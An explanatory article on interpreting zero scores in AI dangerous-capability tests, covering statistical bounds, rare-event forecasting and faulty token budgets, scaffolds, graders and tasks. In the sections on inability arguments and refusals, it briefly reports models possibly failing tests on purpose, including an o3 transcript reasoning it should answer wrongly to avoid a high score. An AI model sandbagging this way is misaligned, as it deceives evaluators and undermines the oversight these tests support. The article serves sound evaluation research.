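# What a zero score on a hard AI capability test does and does not show

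## What does a score of zero mean in a capability test?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory experiment. Developers and government institutes run these tests partly to find out whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm. On the hardest tests, a model may fail every attempt and score zero. A zero can mean that the model cannot do the dangerous task, and evaluators often interpret it that way and conclude that releasing the model adds little risk of that kind. But a model can also score zero if it succeeds one time in twenty, if it stalls just before the end, or if the test is broken.

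*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for such testing. It argues that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities to make responsible decisions about training, release and security. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that guarding a model against theft and misuse also slows development and restricts useful applications, so developers want to know when a model is dangerous enough to justify these protections.

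### What makes a capability dangerous

Almost any skill can help someone do damage, so evaluators start from a harm and work backwards. They first describe who might cause it and how. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) combines an actor, a route to harm and a target. In its example, a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. Experts in the field then look for the bottleneck, which is whatever currently stops such people. For biological weapons it might be practical laboratory skill, an example from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes how large AI developers test their models.

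A capability threshold is the level at which a skill becomes dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at that level and within a margin of it. Tests at the threshold are hard by design, and a model well below it should score zero on them.

Evaluators cannot have a model carry out a real attack, so they substitute a safe proxy task. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) recommends choosing a proxy so that a model that cannot do it also could not carry out the harmful plan. A zero on the proxy is evidence that the model could not carry out the plan only to the extent that the proxy meets this condition.

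### How evaluators run and score an attempt

Most hard tests now involve agents. An agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) together with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, opening web pages and editing files. Engineers call that software a scaffold or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines the usual terms. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript records everything the agent wrote and did during the trial. A grader, usually code, then checks the outcome. If the task is to book a flight, the grader checks the database for the reservation and ignores the agent's claim to have booked it.

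Each attempt also has a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write, measured in word fragments called tokens. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cybersecurity tasks when it compares models over time. It allows up to 100 million on its "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks for the agent to attack, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Evaluators repeat each task because a model behaves differently from one run to the next. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used ten repetitions per model by default.

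The simplest way to score a trial is by end-to-end success, which means the agent completed the whole task without help. Complete success scores 1 and anything less scores 0. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) applies a strict version of this measure to web-browsing agents. Each task has several milestones, each milestone has several steps, and the task scores 1 only if every step is correct. An agent that gets one step wrong receives the same score as an agent that did nothing. The paper describes this measure as too coarse for such difficult tasks and adds three others that give partial credit.

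Evaluators still have good reasons to prefer the strict score. Harm usually requires the complete result. An intruder who gets most of the way to a protected database has not stolen the data. Complete success is also easy to verify. SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, accepts a solution only if the program's failing checks now pass and no others break. Partial scores require someone to decide which intermediate steps count and for how much. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) addresses the objection that such choices are contestable and can make scores look more objective than they are. It replies that an outcome-only score also depends on a choice, because it treats every successful route as equivalent, and recommends that evaluators report final success and process quality separately.

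Test designers choose hard tasks because easy ones stop being informative. By May 2026, two new models were succeeding nearly every time on the longest of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, so the institute could no longer tell where the models' abilities ended. It began developing harder tests. Current models are likely to score at or near zero on tests designed to remain informative for later models.

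### Three models with the same score

Suppose a task has ten steps, each depending on the one before. An agent starts on one computer in a simulated office network and must finish by retrieving a file from a protected server. The grader checks only whether the agent retrieved the file. Three hypothetical models each make ten attempts.

| Model | What it does | Average steps completed | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of scoring 0 out of 10 |
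|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completes step 1, never step 2 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| B | Completes steps 1 to 8, never step 9 | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| C | Completes any step it reaches three times in four | 2.8 | 5.6% | 56% |

Model C's chance of finishing the task is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056. Its chance of failing all ten attempts is (1 − 0.056)¹⁰, or about 0.56, so zero is its most likely score. If C scores zero, all three models have the same score, even though one barely starts the task, another lacks a single skill near the end, and C can already complete the whole task occasionally.

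Statisticians call it a floor effect when a test is so hard that weak test-takers of different abilities all score at or near zero, and their scores can't be used to tell them apart. An intelligence test written for adults has this effect when small children take it.

The fourth column of the table is the true success rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds under a stated set-up. It is known exactly in the invented example, but in practice evaluators can only estimate it from a finite number of attempts. That number limits the test's resolution, the smallest difference in success rate that it can detect. With ten attempts, the score can only be a multiple of 10%. A model whose true success rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, will still fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time. Statistical methods can estimate how high the true rate could be after a given run of failures.

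Counting steps would distinguish A from B, but it would also rank C well below B, even though C is the only one of the three that ever retrieves the file.

### Four explanations of a zero

Model A may be unable to do the task under any set-up. In that case, more attempts, a larger budget, better tools and further training on similar problems would all leave its score at zero. An evaluator who wants to call a model safe because it is incapable needs something close to this explanation to be true. This explanation is the hardest to establish, since nobody can try every set-up.

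Another possibility is that the model succeeds rarely, like model C, and the evaluator made too few attempts to see a success. Success rates on hard tasks are often low enough for this to happen. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is close to 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have recorded a zero about one time in three.

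The model may instead complete much of the task but not all of it, like model B. AISI found something similar when it tested models on designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. By 2025 models could identify the DNA sequences they needed and retrieve them from online databases with only high-level instructions. They still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example because they put the sequences together in the wrong order. Grading only the finished design would have revealed little of their skill at retrieval.

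Finally, the test may be faulty. The task may be impossible as written, the grader may reject correct answers, or the agent's tools may not work. Anthropic's engineers regard this as the usual explanation when a current model fails all of about 100 trials at an ordinary development task. They describe tasks that asked the agent to write a program without naming the file to put it in, although the grader looked for a particular file. In tests of dangerous capabilities, models trained to decline harmful requests may also refuse to take part. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) reports both refusals and tool-use faults among 6,390 transcripts from AISI's own safety tests. The test's token budget may also be too small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model tested could finish "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million tokens, so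 a zero at 10 million would have reflected the cap.

A zero score can have more than one explanation at once, and each needs its own check. More attempts can reveal rare successes. Transcripts and step counts show whether the model completed part of the task. A reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader, proves that the task is solvable. Evaluators can't check for true inability directly. They infer it by ruling out the other explanations, so their confidence in it is limited by how thoroughly they do that.

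### This model and the next one

An inability argument holds that a model is safe in some respect because it can't cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues put it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant and cannot yet walk. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* (2024) points out that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first formal safety arguments for advanced models to rely on it.

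People who argue from a zero score often conflate the claim that the tested model cannot do the task with the claim that the next model will not do it either. The two claims rest on largely different evidence.

The claim about the present model needs evidence that evaluators tried hard enough. Clymer and colleagues ask that the model fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, and that evaluators have reason to think fine-tuning would have brought the capability out. They also ask that the testers be roughly as good as real attackers at devising harmful strategies. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that any amount of such work is enough. They argue that tests can prove a model is capable of at least a certain amount but can't set an upper limit, because there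 is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of it. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type in one test. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

That example is strong evidence against trusting a low score from a single set-up. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that people trying to misuse the model could not get it to succeed. To support that claim, evaluators do not need to find the model's absolute limit; they need to get better results from it than attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, though they think current evaluations fall short of it. They do not think this standard is enough where the worry is a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that its testers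 never found, or might fail tests on purpose. So a well-supported zero shows that people with certain skills, tools and budgets could not get the model to succeed, which is a stronger claim if those people were more skilled and better resourced.

Testing the present model further on a task it failed does not show that it will remain unable to do it. The inability can end even without a new model, because users may modify a released model or build better scaffolds for it. Clymer and colleagues therefore list continued inability as its own step in the argument. To predict whether a successor will also fail, evaluators need evidence of how far the present model is from success and how fast models are closing the gap. A zero on an all-or-nothing test provides neither. If model C's developer raised its reliability on each step from 75% to 90%, its true success rate would go from 5.6% to 35%, and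 ten attempts would almost certainly include a success. The earlier zero would not have distinguished C from A, which might remain unable to do the same task for years.

Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a margin of safety on a continuous scale, by testing the model on easier versions of the task and on its component parts. This approach assumes that a model will show lesser, precursor abilities before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee this order. The precursor and the dangerous ability might appear at the same time, or so close together that no test is run between them.

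A score of zero can be short-lived. No model had completed AISI's second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", until the institute received a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had already tested an earlier version of the model. Scores rose more slowly on software tasks that take a human expert an hour. The best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. Because scores rose in both cases, these examples don't show how often a zero is short-lived.

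## How high can the true success rate be when every attempt fails?

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task may still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. If the rate were any higher, ten failures in a row would be unlikely. More failed attempts would lower this upper bound, but never to zero.

### The bound after a run of failures

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt does not affect another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 50%, a model would fail ten times in a row in about one test in 1,000, so an evaluator who sees ten failures can rule that rate out. If p were 5%, it would happen in 60% of tests, and the evaluator can't rule it out. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5%. The upper bound is therefore the rate at which n failures have exactly a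 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a simpler approximation. The result is n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its estimate of p is too high for short runs but accurate to within half a percentage point from about 30 attempts.

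| Attempts, all failed | Exact bound | Rule of three | Chance that a model with a 0.1% success rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 5% |

Statisticians call this a 95% bound because the procedure gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. It does not mean that this model's true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That claim would need an assumption about which rates were likely before the test.

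Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same bound and warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless. They also use the formula to find how many patients a trial needs. In their example, up to 31% of patients who take a certain cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also received a protective treatment and none lost hearing, the researchers could conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with this treatment was below 31%.

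The same calculation gives the number of attempts an evaluator needs. It takes 299 straight failures to show that a success rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, so 299 attempts could use almost 30 billion tokens.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any report of zero events for how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The bound accounts only for the number of attempts, and it holds only for the scaffold and token budget the evaluators used.

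### How prior evidence changes the estimate

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which describes how likely each success rate seemed before the test, and updates it on the failures. This gives a new probability for each rate, but these probabilities depend on the prior. Here are the results for ten failures under several priors.

| Assumption before the test | Average estimate of the rate | 95% upper limit |
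|---|---|---|
| None (the exact bound) | – | 26% |
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 8.3% | 24% |
| Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% | 4.5% | 17% |
| Even odds that the model cannot do the task at all; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| A near-identical model, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, has the same rate | 18% | 33% |

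Statisticians use the equal-likelihood prior and the Jeffreys prior when they want to assume as little as possible, yet the average estimates from the two priors differ by almost a factor of two. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use such conflicts to argue for informative priors, which include what the analyst already knows. With no successes in the data, any prior has a large influence on the estimate.

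A Bayesian estimate is easy to misuse in a safety argument. An evaluator who starts with even odds that the model cannot do the task will be 92% sure of it after ten failures. Much of that confidence comes from the starting odds, which a sceptical reader may not share. The evaluator can avoid this problem by also reporting the exact bound and giving the evidence for the prior separately.

The exact bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that no trial participant had, which can make those effects look more common than they are. The same could happen with AI tests. A model that fails ten attempts at one task has a bound of 26%, while a model that succeeds in 3 of 300 attempts at another has an estimated rate of 1%. Ranking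 the tasks by those numbers would make the first look easier, even though only the second has any recorded successes.

### Attempts on one task and on many

Three hundred failures at one task put the success rate on that task below 1%, but they set no upper bound on the rate for any other task, because repeating one task does not sample others.

Evaluators usually spread their attempts over a suite of tasks and may then pool the results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 30 tasks and fails all 300. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 1% on its average success rate across the tasks, but the bound for each task is still 26%. The model might be unable to do 29 of the tasks and succeed one time in five on the other. Its average rate would then be 0.67%, below the pooled bound, and it would score zero on the whole suite about 11% of the time. A user who cared only about the solvable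 task would need five attempts on average to succeed.

Giving the model one attempt at each of 300 different tasks has a different weakness. If evaluators drew those tasks at random from all the tasks that worry them, 300 failures would put the average success rate across all such tasks below about 1%. But a model that always solves 1% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same average as a model that solves every task in 1% of attempts. Experts also choose dangerous tasks rather than drawing them at random, so a statistical bound does not extend to the tasks they left out. A report of zero successes is therefore much more informative if it gives the number of attempts at each task as well as the total.

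### A small rate over many attempts

If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.1%, the model has only a 1% chance of succeeding in a ten-attempt test, but a 63% chance over 1,000 attempts and a 99.995% chance if users try 10,000 times. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) similarly expect that events testers could almost never observe will occur regularly once the public uses a model.

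In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The coverage of Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. On real software repairs, 250 attempts raised a DeepSeek model's coverage from 15.9% to 56%, above the 43% that the best system of the time achieved with one attempt.

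All eight Pythia models failed every programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, which puts their success rate on any one problem below about 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models failed because their training data contained too little code. A long run of failures can also come from a faulty test. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model, failed a single grade-school arithmetic problem on all 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for that problem turned out to be wrong.

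Coverage of a whole benchmark rises more slowly than the formula predicts for a single task. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate on half the tasks and a 0.01% rate on the rest. After 100 attempts at each task, it will have solved nearly all of the easier half and about 1% of the harder half. Solving 63% of the harder half would take 10,000 attempts at each task.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use this effect to explain a pattern in the earlier results. The negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls as a power law, in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b is a constant for that model and benchmark, even though on each task it falls exponentially, which is much faster. They prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears when the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. A small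 b means the benchmark has many tasks with tiny success rates, so coverage keeps rising slowly for a long time.

This lets evaluators learn something about tasks that show only failures. With N attempts per task, they can't measure a success rate between zero and 1/N, but they can count how many tasks fall in that range. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the whole distribution of success rates, including that count, and use it to predict the results of more attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improve the fit by modelling the number of successes on each task directly. They also give each new attempt to a task with the fewest successes so far, since easy tasks add little information about rare successes. Their predictions came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem.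 Some of the earlier methods predicted success rates above 100%.

These methods do not help much when a model scores zero on every task, because they need some successes to fit. Kazdan and colleagues also assume every success rate is above zero. Their method therefore treats a task the model can't do as one it solves very rarely, and predicts that enough attempts will solve it. They could not check predictions for rates below about one in 10,000. An evaluator with no successes can keep sampling until one appears, a method called PassUntil, but this may take a very long time.

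The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A person who reads the error message after each failure and adjusts the next request may succeed much sooner. Kazdan and colleagues exclude this kind of persistence from their analysis.

### When someone must recognise the success

One success among 10,000 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Computers can check programs by running tests and can check formal proofs line by line, so higher coverage in those fields directly produces more solved problems. Most mathematics word problems have no such checker. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of these problems rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answers without an answer key, either by choosing the most common answer, which misses a correct answer that appears only once in 10,000 attempts, or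 by using a second model to score each answer. The best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The danger of a low success rate therefore depends on how easily someone can repeat the task and recognize a success. An intruder knows at once whether an attack has broken into a server, and can run thousands of attempts against a private copy of the software without alerting anyone. A novice who asks for help with laboratory work can't easily tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one, and might need days and expensive materials to test each. A success rate of 0.1% is more worrying for the attack than for the laboratory work.

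Automatic checkers can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that, for 35 of 122 problems in the programming benchmark, the tests rejected solutions the benchmark lists as correct. In the software repair benchmark, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave different results for the same solution. Over thousands of attempts, a checker with a small error rate can pass more wrong solutions than correct ones.

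### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's behaviour over many thousands of queries from a test with a few hundred. They mainly wanted to know whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests would eventually comply with one. Their method relies on the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the behaviour. This probability can be one in a million, and it differs from query to query even when every response in the test was a refusal.

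The riskiest queries account for much of the danger, so the researchers studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the top group becomes ten times smaller. If it falls by a third again with each further factor of ten, it will be about 2.7 for the top query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the top query in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

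The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution they come from. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Under their assumption, once scores are high enough, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

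In the main experiment, a model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers computed the probability that each of four Anthropic models would give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

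Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude of the true value. A forecast of 1%, for example, counts as accurate if the true value is between 0.1% and 10%. Across all settings, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

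The method also worked when the researchers measured elicitation probabilities by sampling at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. In some cases, no test query had produced the behaviour more than half the time, but a later query did. The method correctly forecast this in 75% of those cases.

All these results assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new applications for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful queries without trying to defeat the safeguards. One rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful response from about one in eight million to 28%. If real users phrase their requests differently from the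 testers, a forecast could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

The method would also be hard to apply to a zero on a long agent task. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a short answer directly from the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. Nobody can do that for a 32-step attack on a network, where the outcome depends on how the computers respond. Evaluators would have to estimate the probability from repeated attempts, and if every attempt failed, they would have no nonzero estimates to extrapolate from. The forecasts also concern more queries to the same model, so a successor would need its own measurements.

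### Rates too small to sample

Angell and colleagues found that safety-trained models that almost always refuse a request will often comply if sampled enough times. With one response per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. With 10,000 responses per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The researchers estimated such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from an altered version of the model that complies more often, and then correcting for the alteration.

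That approach suits a model that has the ability but refuses to use it. If a model fails because it lacks a skill, evaluators may have no altered version that succeeds more often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards the unfinished responses that look most likely to end in the rare event.

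Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break a rare event into a series of more common stages and multiply their probabilities. If each of three stages has a 1% chance once the previous one has occurred, the event has a one-in-a-million chance, and a few hundred samples at each stage could be enough to estimate it. They tested their method on very small models, for single-word outputs with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some competing methods gave an estimate of exactly zero because their search found no example, even though the true rate was above zero. Others tended to overestimate, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that these may be preferable when the risk is catastrophic.

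## When does a zero come from the test and not the model?

A run of failures puts an upper bound on a model's likely success rate, but only for the set-up in which the model was tested. If that set-up is faulty, as with the arithmetic problem whose answer key was wrong, more failed attempts lower the bound, but we learn nothing about the model from them.

A model can score zero because of a fault in the token budget, scaffold, grader or task, or because it refuses to take part. In most documented cases, fixing the fault raised a benchmark score that was already above zero. These cases are still relevant because every point gained came from attempts that would otherwise have counted as failures.

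### Token budgets

AISI acknowledges that its cap of 2.5 million tokens on shorter cybersecurity tasks understates what models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that would take a human expert about eight hours or more. Without the cap, it also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with much larger token budgets, which AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a zero on each of those tasks. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so a cap that barely affected an older model's score may lower a newer model's score more.

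Agents also need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer, and AISI found that this holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, such as simulated attacks on whole networks.

Extra tokens do not help on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five public benchmarks with more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

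| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

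The gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is one or two problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks had little room to rise because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget was tiny, yet a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

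### Scaffolds and tools

Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of developers, reports that changing only the scaffold moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The effect was larger on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark team's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The earlier Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code. The team is unsure why the two models differ. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the standard scaffold's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Evaluators who keep the same scaffold for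 a fair comparison may therefore underestimate the newer model.

A model can also score zero because the test didn't provide a tool it needed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which adding a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%. They also cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Some of those errors come from the model, because a model that misuses a working tool lacks a skill the task requires, although a better scaffold might make up for it.

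The connection to the model can also cause failures. When Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned error messages, empty responses or answers that broke off early. Epoch AI counted errors as failures in this experiment to measure how much the choice of host mattered, but it normally resolves them before publishing results. An evaluator who skipped that step could mistake a server fault for a lack of ability.

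### Refusals

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examines 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up easily on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided".

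Refusals at these rates would not produce a zero if they were spread evenly across tasks. A model that would otherwise succeed half the time, and refuses one attempt in ten, still succeeds 45% of the time. But an agent that always refuses the same seven of 71 tasks, and no others, also has a refusal rate of about 10%, and it scores zero on those seven. If those are the most dangerous tasks, the zeros fall where evaluators most want to know what the model can do. Reporting refusal rates for each task, rather than only an overall rate, would reveal this.

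Some refusals are hard to recognise. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish open refusals from cases where the model stops working without explanation. Graders count both as failures. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer incorrectly because too high a physics score would count against it.

### Graders that reject correct answers

Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score rose from 78% to 95% when the benchmark team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth that was impossible. Anthropic reports that in one case the grader rejected 96.12 because the answer on file was 96.124991…. The team had run each task three times by hand and used the results to set a range of acceptable answers. When all three runs gave the same number, the range left no room for rounding. Nobody noticed the problem while the best agents scored around 20%,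 because few of them got far enough to give a correct answer.

Software benchmarks often grade answers with tests that the original programmers wrote to check their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were never mentioned in the instructions. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the instructions.

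The 59.4% applies to problems that o3 found difficult. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so the faulty ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. A zero on one of the last unsolved tasks in an old benchmark is therefore more suspect than a zero on a new test that no model has begun to solve.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete work passes, so faulty graders can make a model look either more or less capable than it is.

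*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues at Stanford University, describes a quicker way to find faulty questions than reviewing every one by hand. The method uses statistics from measurement theory to flag questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each one, and people review it. One benchmark's grader accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), 84% of the questions flagged across nine benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. In one comparison, corrections moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

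The 84% figure measures false alarms, not how many faulty questions the method missed. The method would be less useful on a test where every model scores zero, because no question would stand out from the rest.

### Tasks with errors

In τ-Bench Airline, agents act as customer service staff for an airline. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer broke the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's strictest score is the share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five. When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average score across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply a score of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so those tasks were nearly automatic zeros.

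An error in a test can also penalise a model for following instructions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, found that some of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic notes that models aiming for the stated target did worse than models that ignored it.

Tests written by experts can still contain such errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced corrections to 42% of the problems in a benchmark that professional mathematicians had written and vetted. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Errors like these matter less for choosing the best model than for arguing that a model can't do a task, because that argument depends on the score itself.

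### Reading transcripts

A transcript shows what the agent tried and where it failed. To find the faults in τ-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents almost always failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They gave two language models the instructions, transcript, agent's answer and reference answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent's answer deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each question themselves.

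Transcripts can also help explain a zero. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI found that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure gave little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

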